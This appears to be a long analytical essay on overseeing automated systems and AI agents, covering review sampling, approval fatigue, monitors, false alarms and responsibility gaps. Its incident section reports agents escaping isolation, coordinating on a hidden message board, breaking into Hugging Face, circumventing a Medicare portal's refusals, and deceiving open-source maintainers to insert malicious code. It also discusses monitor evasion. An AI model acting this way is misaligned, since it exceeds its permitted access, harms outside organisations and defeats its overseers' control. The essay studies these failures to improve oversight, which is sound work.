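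The remedy is to break the figures down by group. In *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, Santoro imagines a police dispatch system that sends too many officers to minority neighbourhoods, and argues that evaluations must cover effects on different communities as well as accuracy. The director could ask for payment times by supplier size. She would still miss a group she hadn't thought of, such as suppliers who send paper invoices.

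Checking many groups creates false alarms. If the director compares 20 groups, and each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a difference that is only luck, she has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). She would do better to choose the most important groups beforehand and check any surprise against the next month's data.

### What a sample can find

Reviewers who can't read every action read a sample. If a proportion p of all actions is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen actions contain no fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%. A reviewer who finds no faults among 300 actions can therefore be 95% confident only that the true fault rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

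In a system that takes a million actions a day, 1% is 10,000 faults a day. To bring the bound down to 100 a day, the reviewer would need a clean sample of 30,000 actions, which would take 250 hours to check at 30 seconds each. These figures assume that she recognises every fault she sees. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly after a wrong suggestion. If she caught faults at that rate, the bound from a clean sample of 300 would rise to about 22,000 faults a day.

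The bound is even weaker for a small group. A random sample of 300 invoices contains only about 30 from small suppliers. Even if all 30 are fine, the fault rate for those suppliers could be as high as about 10%.

The reviewer can find more faults by looking where she expects them. Suppose 10,000 of the million actions are of a risky kind, with a fault rate of 5%, and the other 990,000 have a rate of 0.1%. The risky actions then contain 500 faults and the rest contain 990. A random sample of 300 actions would contain less than half a fault on average, while 300 risky actions would contain about 15. But a reviewer who read only risky actions would miss all the faults among the rest, which are two-thirds of the total. She could spend most of her time on risky actions and the remainder on a random sample, which would also show her whether she had misjudged the risks.

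Complaints can reveal harms that nobody at the company had considered, such as the vans outside the school. But they depend on people knowing that something has gone wrong and having a reason to say so. Suppliers will call when the software underpays them but may keep quiet when it pays them twice. Drivers can't complain about paying an extra 3 cents a litre if they don't know what the price would have been with competition.

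Mondaq's commentary recommends random samples that bypass the usual review queue, so that reviewers can't anticipate which outputs will be checked. It also warns that checks on individual actions are poorly suited to detecting drift, a system's gradual movement away from its intended purpose. Every payment on day 54 and every price at the petrol station complies with the rule. To find these harms, somebody has to compare groups or periods, or compare results with the software on and off, as Luo and colleagues did by alternating two cooling controllers daily.

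### How often to review the limits

The right interval between reviews depends on how fast conditions change. Suppose the director's rules are well chosen on the day she sets them, and that from then on the harm they allow grows by g pounds per day, every day. After t days the harm is running at g × t pounds a day. If she reviews the rules every T days and corrects them completely, the average harm is g × T/2 a day. If a review costs c pounds, reviews cost c/T a day. The total is lowest when the two are equal:

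T = √(2c/g)

If a review costs £2,000 and harm grows by £10 a day, the best interval between reviews, T, is 20 days. If conditions change four times as fast, the director should review every 10 days instead. Shopkeepers can use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock.

Some harms shouldn't be traded against the cost of a review. For these, the director needs to know the margin m between the present situation and unacceptable harm, the speed v at which conditions use up that margin, and the time L that she needs to change the rules:

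T ≤ m/v − L

If 0.4% of payments are wrong, the rate is rising by 0.1 percentage points a month, and the most she can accept is 1%, she has six months before errors reach that level. If a new rule takes a month to write and test, she should review at least every five months.

Both formulas assume that reviewers will notice the change, which is difficult when faults are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the fault rate has doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, a reviewer would need to check about 23,500 random actions at each of two reviews, which would take nearly 200 hours each time. Frequent reviews must therefore rely mostly on figures that a computer can count, such as the number of invoices between £9,000 and £10,000. A sudden rise in that number would reveal the split bills long before a random sample did.

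Conditions can also change suddenly, so reviews at fixed intervals are not enough. A station owner who reviewed her pricing software every January would have learned about the changes of summer 2017 half a year late. She would do better to also review it whenever a neighbour starts changing prices more often or her supplier updates the software.

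## AI agents with open-ended tasks

Pricing software can only set prices, so its owner at least knows what kind of action to look for. An AI agent with a web browser, an email account and access to a company's files can do much of what an office worker does at a keyboard.

Suppose the finance director asks such an agent to recover a £3,000 refund that a supplier owes the company. She expects it to send a few polite emails, but it could also withhold the supplier's next payment, post a complaint on a review site or write to the supplier's other customers. She can forbid any action she thinks of, but she can't be sure she has thought of them all.

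Permitted actions can also combine to cause harm. An accounts agent has to open files of bank details and email suppliers. If it emails a supplier right after opening a file, the details may end up in the email. For an agent with 30 tools, a filter has 30 kinds of action to check, but there are 870 ordered pairs of different tools (30 × 29) and 24,360 ordered triples. Nobody will write a rule for each combination, and limits written in ordinary language leave the agent room to interpret them.

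Agents also tend to try another approach when one fails, and the people who wrote their limits may never have considered it. A thermostat that can't get the room to 20 °C, by contrast, just leaves the boiler on. The security specialist Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such unsanctioned conduct by agents "genie behavior", presumably after the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

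### How people supervise agents

Software engineers were the first to use agents on a large scale, so most of the evidence concerns them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with agents built on the company's Claude models. Many took place in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, which put new users in the loop. Users could switch to automatic approval and could also interrupt the agent while it worked.

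People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching for trouble, which would move them from in the loop to on the loop.

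This is plausible, but the second change is small. The Decoder says the interruption rate rises slightly, and experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interrupting. Not every interruption means that the user caught a mistake. In 32% of interruptions the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

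People supervised agents less on harder tasks. Among agents that other companies had built on Claude, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Claude Code partly made up for this by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

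Across nearly a million actions by these companies' agents, 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still roughly 8,000 actions. Claude itself made these classifications, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. They also could not see human review outside the traffic they studied, so actual supervision could be higher.

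Anthropic's later publication, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives a better idea of how useful approval is. Users approved 97% of requests to take a single action, which could be right, since most requests are probably harmless. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. A user may reject a safe plan because she wants something else, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how much danger users caught. It does suggest that people think more carefully about plans than about single actions, which supports asking for their judgement at an earlier stage.

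Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 13.6% of testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Earlier evidence on automation bias left it unclear how much repetition matters, and these results suggest that it matters a lot. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, who may refuse more often.

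Given figures like these, learning from approvals is risky. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System* suggests that when people repeatedly approve similar actions, a company may be able to automate those decisions safely. That works only if the people were actually judging the actions. Before automating, a company could check this by planting requests that should be refused, as Anthropic did, and counting how many are approved.

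Some engineers now write a coding agent's whole loop in advance, in a "loop specification" that sets out what starts the work, what the goal is, how to check the result and when to stop. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) examined 50 published specifications. Eighteen included human approval, mostly before actions that were destructive, involved money, changed live systems or reached the outside world. This is the same idea as sending payments above £10,000 to the clerk.

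Only one of the 50 loops used a person as its main check on the results. Thirty-five relied mainly on automatic tests or fixed rules, and 11 on an AI model's evaluation. But a person still had to start 78% of the loops, which means few ran unattended for long periods. Macedo classified the loops alone, from a single public catalogue, and acknowledges that someone else might classify some of them differently. People may also publish tidier loops than the ones they use at work.

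### The incidents of summer 2026

Between June and July 2026, agents in three sets of tests acted against outside systems or people without permission.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Medicare portal | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards | Internal research test | Cybersecurity test with developers' filters off |
| Limit | No internet access and no contact between separate agents | The portal's refusals | The scope of the task, with no explicit ban on deceiving outsiders |
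| What the agents crossed | Both limits, then the security of several companies | Access controls on non-public files | The scope of the task, in 19 actions |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, and separately OpenAI | OpenAI, in a later review | The institute's security team |
| Time until the tester noticed | 8 days from the break-in | At least six weeks | Up to three days |

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. It had tried to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, isolated from one another. In May, during training, agents began leaving messages for each other on an internal system, and some reached the internet. One of OpenAI's teams saw signs of both the messages and the internet access in late May.

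On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity, but on-call staff decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A week later the agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders who handled it did not know about the agents' message board, which the repairs happened to erase. OpenAI then resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents had a new board and were back on the internet.

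OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

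Most of the agents already had the answer to their task. Some had read online that the test would also check how they found it, so they kept looking for a method that would pass. OpenAI says its version of the test did not include this check, and the break-in did not improve their scores. Some other agents came across the message board, described the activity in their reasoning as unethical, and did not take part.

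OpenAI had not given these agents the protections it gives customers. In its later tests, adding the standard ChatGPT instructions and software around a model could reduce the model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would do this. It also shows how much the agents' behavior depended on the missing protections.

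In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent had a more ordinary task, researching public spending on medicines. On 18 June, a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused it some information. The agent found a way around the refusals, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

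OpenAI discovered the breach in August while reviewing its models' past conduct. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, in an email to a public mailbox. OpenAI said it had been validating and investigating the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems also missed the breach, and that the prime minister said an investigation would examine why. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts revealed delays in Canberra as well.

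The third case comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

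Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in what must have been 9 of its 43 runs. That 21% should not be taken as the model's usual rate, because the runs were not independent (some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind) and AISI can't yet tell how far the agents reasoned as if the outside world were part of the exercise. AISI also says it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

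The delay in reacting arose at a different stage in each case. AISI took up to three days to detect the activity but ended every run within an hour of the alert. In the Medicare case, nobody detected anything until long after the agent had finished. OpenAI had its first signs more than six weeks before the break-in and an alert two weeks before it, so a faster detector would have helped little unless somebody had also decided to stop the test.

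### Tasks with no permitted solution

Many of the agents were working on tasks that they could not complete, or that appeared impossible, within their limits. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Such tasks can't fully explain the agents' conduct, because AISI saw similar conduct in some runs where the agent had what it needed.

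The battery's controller brings its power to zero in such moments. An agent needs an equivalent fallback, such as stopping and reporting that it can't do the task. In Macedo's collection, 74% of the loops specified the ways the work could end. A well-written loop distinguishes success from being blocked, making no progress or running out of budget, and never counts an error as a success. OpenAI says it is now training its models to recognise broken tasks and stop safely or ask for clarification.

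The finance director could do the same with a sentence in her instructions: "If the supplier refuses twice, stop and tell me." She could also limit the agent's access, for example by letting it write to only five addresses, because she could never list everything it must not do. AISI is adopting tighter network controls for this reason, and will require its staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Access limits can also fail, as when OpenAI's agents got around one.

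### Monitors that check every action

An automated monitor is a separate program, often an AI model itself, that examines an agent's actions and blocks suspicious ones or alerts a person. It doesn't need the complete list of forbidden actions that a hard limit requires, and it doesn't get tired as a person would.

In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When Anthropic gave the classifier the same dangerous commands that its 1,053 testers had seen, it blocked 89% of them, while the testers had blocked 13.6%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people blocked only 6 that the classifier had allowed.

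Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans from 14 August 2026. On 22 October it announced that most of its Claude apps would do the same the next week. A machine will therefore take the place of many users who were nominally in the loop for each action, unless they change the setting.

The figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, so subtler harm might be harder to catch. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with attacks designed to defeat it. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those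 who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

If the classifier blocks an agent three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This leaves the hardest cases to people, who did badly in the experiment. It may work better than ordinary approval, though, because a request that arrives after several blocks gives the user a reason to look closely. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves.

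OpenAI's main proposal is a monitor that reads a model's actions and its chain of thought, the text the model generates as it works through a problem, and alerts staff. OpenAI already used such monitors elsewhere but had not run them on the July test. It now requires them for training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

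Under the new rule, staff who are unsure would need a reason to let a test continue. On 27 June, they let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. A group of agents can still do a lot in the half hour before the deadline. Dubach, a blogger who cites Hugging Face's own timeline, counts about 17,600 recovered actions in roughly four and a half days, or about 160 an hour. At that rate, the agents would take about 80 actions before the deadline. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically.

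### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and ten of those actions are harmful. A monitor catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On average, it raises 9.9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day, so only about one alarm in 100 is real.

In general, if p is the share of actions that are harmful, s the share of those that the monitor catches and f the share of harmless actions that it wrongly flags, then:

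share of alarms that are true = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

When harm is rare, the false-alarm rate f matters far more than the catch rate s. Raising s from 99% to 100% would add one true alarm every ten days. Lowering f changes the reviewers' whole job:

| False-alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
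| 0.001% | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |

If each alarm takes five minutes to investigate, the alarms in the first row would take 84 hours a day, or the work of ten to eleven people. These reviewers would also be in the position Bainbridge described, watching for something that rarely happens. Since 99% of the alarms would be false, a reviewer could dismiss every one without reading it and seldom be wrong.

The catch rate in the table stays at 99%, but in practice a monitor that flags less usually misses more. A company can reduce this trade-off by judging a series of actions together, because harmful conduct by agents often continues for many steps, as it did at Hugging Face. A monitor that flags little and catches 30% of harmful actions has a 97% chance of catching at least one in a series of ten harmful actions (1 − 0.7¹⁰), if its misses are independent. Judging actions together doesn't help when the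 first harmful action does all the damage.

Another option is to have a second monitor check the alarms. If it passes on 95% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones, people receive about 29 alarms a day, of which 9 are real. However, one more harmful action gets through every two days.

False alarms are less of a burden when the monitor blocks actions, since nobody has to investigate each one. According to Anthropic, Claude usually responds to a block by finding a safer way to continue or asking the user. But an agent that tries another way after each block may eventually find one that the monitor doesn't recognise as harmful. The Medicare agent also found another way when it was refused. A monitor therefore needs to count how often it has blocked the same agent, as auto mode does.

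### Shared blind spots

All these calculations are less reassuring if the monitor tends to miss the same things as the agent. Two models with similar training may both treat an action as acceptable when it isn't. Macedo recommends never letting the model that does the work approve it, and giving the checker a separate context. Only 18% of the loops in his collection separated the two roles, although most of the loops that relied on a model's judgment did.

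Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1%, so with ten harmful actions a day, one gets past them every 100 days on average. But if 5% of harmful actions are of a kind that none of the three can recognise, one gets through about every two days, and adding a fourth similar monitor won't help.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning have another weakness, because they work only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. In September 2026, OpenAI said that this check had become less reliable, and responded to the concern by describing monitoring as one of several layers of protection. How reassuring that is depends on whether the other layers also rely on the model's reasoning.

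The summer's incidents give some support to using different kinds of evidence. AISI's alert came from general security monitoring, which detected unusual data leaving its systems. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came from its cybersecurity monitoring. At the software project that AISI's agent targeted, the last layer of defence was a maintainer who was suspicious. None of these depended on an agent's account of its own reasoning. This doesn't show that reading the reasoning would have worked less well, because OpenAI's monitors were not running on the test.

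OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company had already used lessons from the incident to make the monitors better at recognising that kind of conduct, so testing them on the same incident is weak evidence of how they would do on a different one. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and staff had already let the test continue after the alert on 27 June.

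A fairer test uses attacks that the monitor's developers have never seen. Apollo Research withheld one such set from Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the classifier caught about half of the attacks in this set that it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Companies can repeat such tests as often as they like without making the monitor less attentive. Even if the monitor caught every planted attack, the result would apply only to similar attacks.

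Reviews also have to examine how people responded to the alerts. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers the break-in but starts ten days after the on-call staff decided to let the test run. AISI also plans an independent review by METR, but they had not yet agreed on its scope when AISI published its report. Reviewers need a say in which dates a review covers if it is to examine the organisation's decisions as well as its agents.

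## Whether rule-setters are in control and answerable

OpenAI staff decided to let the test continue on 27 June, and anyone who reviews the incident can ask them why. It is harder to say who should answer for the break-in two weeks later, because nobody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face. People above the loop are often in this position, and they may doubt both that they control what the machine does and that anyone can fairly blame them for it.

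### Control at a distance

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments used it to demand that people, not computers, stay in control of decisions to use lethal force, but they had not agreed on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed an account of it, intended also for civilian machines such as self-driving cars.

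They started from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who think a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. A man whose phobia keeps him indoors while someone lies hurt in the street fails the first test, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, which gives them two conditions for control:

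- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects.

Tracking depends on what the system would do in different circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. The finance director's payment software could likewise look reliable for years because her suppliers were honest. To find out whether it tracks her wish not to pay cheats, she would have to send it some false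 invoices.

Neither condition requires a person to be nearby when the system acts. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink knowing she would drive. The director's responsibility for a payment on Tuesday can likewise come from the rules she chose three weeks earlier. Choosing the rules can therefore amount to control, provided she first checks what they will lead to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that pilots have a similar duty to check before take-off whether the aircraft's automatic systems will let them do what they ought to do. Designers must not make that check unduly difficult.

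Control from above the loop has a lag, because the software tracks the reasons the director had when she last set the rules. If she decides that small suppliers deserve faster payment, the software will keep paying them on the old schedule until she changes the settings.

A system can also do harm while under control. The petrol station owner wants profit and her pricing software delivers it, so it tracks her reasons very well while drivers overpay. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence. In their view, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack controls it and is therefore to blame. Their definition leaves open whose reasons are relevant. If drivers' reasons counted too, the pricing software would fail the tracking condition.

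### A thermostat, an insulin pump and an agent

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree, which helps in comparing very different machines:

| | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Responds to one reason, reliably | The householder understands it and expects to pay the gas bill |
| Insulin pump | Responds to glucose readings and to what the patient enters | The patient, her clinician and the manufacturer each understand part of it |
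| Agent recovering a refund | Responds to many reasons, unreliably | The director expects to answer for it but can't foresee what it will do |

The thermostat's failures are small and easy to understand. If the householder opens a window on a cold day, the boiler keeps running and the heat escapes outside. She doesn't want this, but she knows why it happens and can turn the temperature down.

The pump can't adjust for a patient's upcoming run unless she switches on its exercise mode. If its tube fails, it no longer responds to how much insulin reaches her, which matters most. She can make up for both problems if she knows about them, so her training is part of what keeps the pump under control.

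How much the patient must understand is disputed. Carnegie Council says no single person can understand and oversee all the sensors, data and code in a complex system. If tracing required that, an airliner would fail the requirement too. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) sets a more practical standard. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, points out that a soldier can fire a mortar without understanding Newtonian physics, but that the army would hesitate to issue one whose developers didn't know how it worked. By this standard, the patient needs to know what the pump does in situations she is likely to meet and when to take over.

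The agent is the hardest case because the director can't tell in advance which reasons it will act on. She wants her £3,000 back, but she also wants to keep the supplier, and she may not have thought to write that down. An agent built on a language model can respond to far more reasons than a thermostat can, so it might take this into account anyway. But in the Hugging Face incident, some agents held back on ethical grounds while hundreds took part.

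Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how tracing can fail for weapons. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Tracing fails because no one both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. The same split could easily arise between the company that built the agent and the director who uses it.

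Restricting the agent to five addresses would help here too, because the director could then imagine most of what might go wrong. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with some machines nobody meets the conditions for blame. His argument has five steps:

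1. We can fairly hold someone responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets that condition. The operating manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she answers for it when it works as described, and the manufacturer answers when it doesn't. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is.
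3. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own rules. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict a particular action.
4. Supervision can't always restore control, because the machine may know more than the supervisor or work too fast for her.
5. So for some actions, nobody had enough knowledge and control to take the blame.

One of Matthias's examples is a group of lifts that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. The lifts leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer can say that the lifts had changed their own settings since it sold them. Such errors are also unavoidable, because the lifts learn by trial and error. Matthias thought society couldn't do without such machines and would have to change its law and morals to deal with the responsibility gap.

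Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, starts from a similar gap and concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons. He imagines an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that a war can be just only if somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Sparrow considers this the least that people owe their enemies, since otherwise they treat them like vermin. He also argues that nobody can suitably take this responsibility. The more the machine decides for itself, the less fair it is to hold its designers or the commander who sent it responsible for what it does, and we cannot meaningfully blame the machine itself.

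Sparrow accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He also doubts that requiring human approval would solve the problem for long, because the military pressures that favour autonomous weapons also favour letting them choose when to fire.

Matthias's argument applies to any machine that learns and is therefore unpredictable, which includes some systems now in use. Sparrow's argument is about an aircraft that acts on reasons of its own, and he says that weapons which merely find their own way to a target raise no new ethical questions. His argument therefore doesn't apply to a battery controller or a payment system, however fast it runs.

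### What people can still answer for

Even if nobody could have predicted the action, somebody decided to use the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She can't predict the result, but she has to answer for it because she chose to rely on the coin. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without proper warnings. He calls this a different point, but it is the main one for people above the loop, because choosing whether to use a system is among the few decisions they make themselves.

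Rule-setters can also answer for the limits they set. Anyone could have predicted that lifts which minimise the average wait would sometimes leave somebody waiting a long time, even though nobody could have predicted that it would be this executive on this day. A rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes would have prevented the long wait. Matthias considers statistical knowledge useless for assigning responsibility because it doesn't guarantee that any particular ride will go well. That may be right about blame for a single ride, but a building manager who knows that one wait in 10,000 will exceed half an hour can still explain why she accepted that figure.

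Testing weakens his third step further. DiNapoli notes that Kepler understood how the planets move decades before Newton explained why, and argues that developers can similarly come to understand an AI system by testing it extensively. Unlike planets, however, some AI systems keep learning. Their test results are reliable only until they learn something new, so people have to repeat the tests.

For the same reason, people can be held responsible for failing to review. The first time an executive is stranded may be bad luck, but after the tenth complaint the building manager can no longer say she didn't know.

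In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous military machines do. This guarantees that somebody will answer for the machines' actions, and that person's consent makes the blame fairer. But it doesn't give the person any more knowledge or control. A general who accepts responsibility in order to get promoted may watch the machines no more closely than before.

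How far these replies close the gap depends on what people want from responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps, in blame, moral accountability, public accountability and the active duty to prevent harm. People above the loop can close most of the last three by explaining their rules, answering to the public where they act on its behalf, and looking for problems before anyone is hurt.

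A gap in blame can remain. Suppose the director tested the software, set sensible limits and reviewed them on time, and it still ruined a small supplier in a way nobody could have foreseen. She can explain herself and the company can pay compensation, but she has done nothing wrong. According to *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the subject, a gap exists when the responsibility we can assign falls short of what we strongly feel somebody should bear. Many people would regard the supplier's ruin as an accident and feel no such shortfall, but they would be less likely to see it that way if the software had killed someone.

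### Who takes the blame

The opposite danger is that someone takes too much blame. In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the human operator nearest to a failure in an automated system takes the blame for it, which protects the system and its designers. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

DiNapoli's example is the American destroyer *John S. McCain*, which collided with an oil tanker near Singapore in August 2017. Ten sailors died. The ship's fairly new touch-screen steering system was running in a backup mode that let one control station take over steering from another. Control moved to a different station by mistake, the crew became confused about who was steering, and the ship turned into the tanker's path.

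The navy's first report blamed the collision mainly on complacency, overconfidence and failure to follow procedures. The navy charged the captain with homicide and a chief petty officer responsible for training on the system with dereliction of duty. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the system's design had made the crew's errors more likely. According to press reports that DiNapoli cites, nobody responsible for developing or installing the system has faced any known consequences.

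Moving people above the loop removes the operator from individual actions, so she can no longer take the blame for them. In that respect it should help. The test driver in the Uber crash could not have become the crumple zone if the car had had no driver. But blame may then fall on somebody else:

- The person who handles escalations. The battery's duty trader sees only the cases that the controller hands over. If she takes fifteen minutes to answer one, her delay is easier to point to than a badly chosen price range.
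- The named owner. If the vendor drafted the payment software's settings and the director only signed them, she may take the blame for choices she didn't understand.
- The technician. The SEC brought its Knight Capital case against the firm, but an internal inquiry could easily have stopped at the person who missed one server.

Moving people above the loop therefore doesn't remove the crumple zone by itself. To see whether it has only moved, an investigator can ask what the person who took the blame could have changed and what she knew at the time. The *McCain*'s captain could have trained his crew better, but he hadn't designed the steering. It is fair to question a director who set the limits herself, had the evidence and could have switched the software off. A director who couldn't change the limits is in much the same position as the Uber driver.

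### The military argument

Both sides of a recent American debate about military AI reject the idea that a human in the loop is enough. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that last-minute human overrides are least reliable where the stakes are highest. DiNapoli argues that the Department of Defense should stop using the word "loop" and require meaningful human control whenever it uses AI to choose targets.

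In Santoro's main example, soldiers have a report linking a threat to a white van, then see one. They can judge it only by weak signs, such as its timing and the way it moves. Santoro argues that if these signs are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model. Otherwise, the soldier is relying on intuition, which stress and fatigue distort. Someone also has to decide how many missed threats to accept to spare harmless vans.

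Some invented numbers show what that decision involves. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 white vans carry explosives:

| Setting | Dangerous vans stopped | Dangerous vans missed | Harmless vans attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 9 | 1 | 50 |
| Strict | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The strict setting spares 40 harmless vans and lets three more bombs through. Santoro thinks political and military leaders should make this choice in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement, because individual soldiers under pressure will make it inconsistently. People in the field should watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong instead of second-guessing each decision.

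He would also hold engineers and procurement officers accountable, using the distinctions armed forces already make between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. An engineer who ignored a known fault would answer for more than one who followed the established tests.

DiNapoli agrees with more of this than the titles of the two pieces suggest. He considers control meaningful if a person keeps the "ability to understand and shape" the system's outcomes. People can exercise this control when they design and test, operate or oversee the system, and less involvement at one stage requires more at another. He compares this to a father who lets his daughter walk ahead in the park because he has taught her to stop at the road, but keeps a closer eye on a neighbour's child. Three of the four organisations whose definitions he compares require that somebody be able to intervene, which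 he considers too strict.

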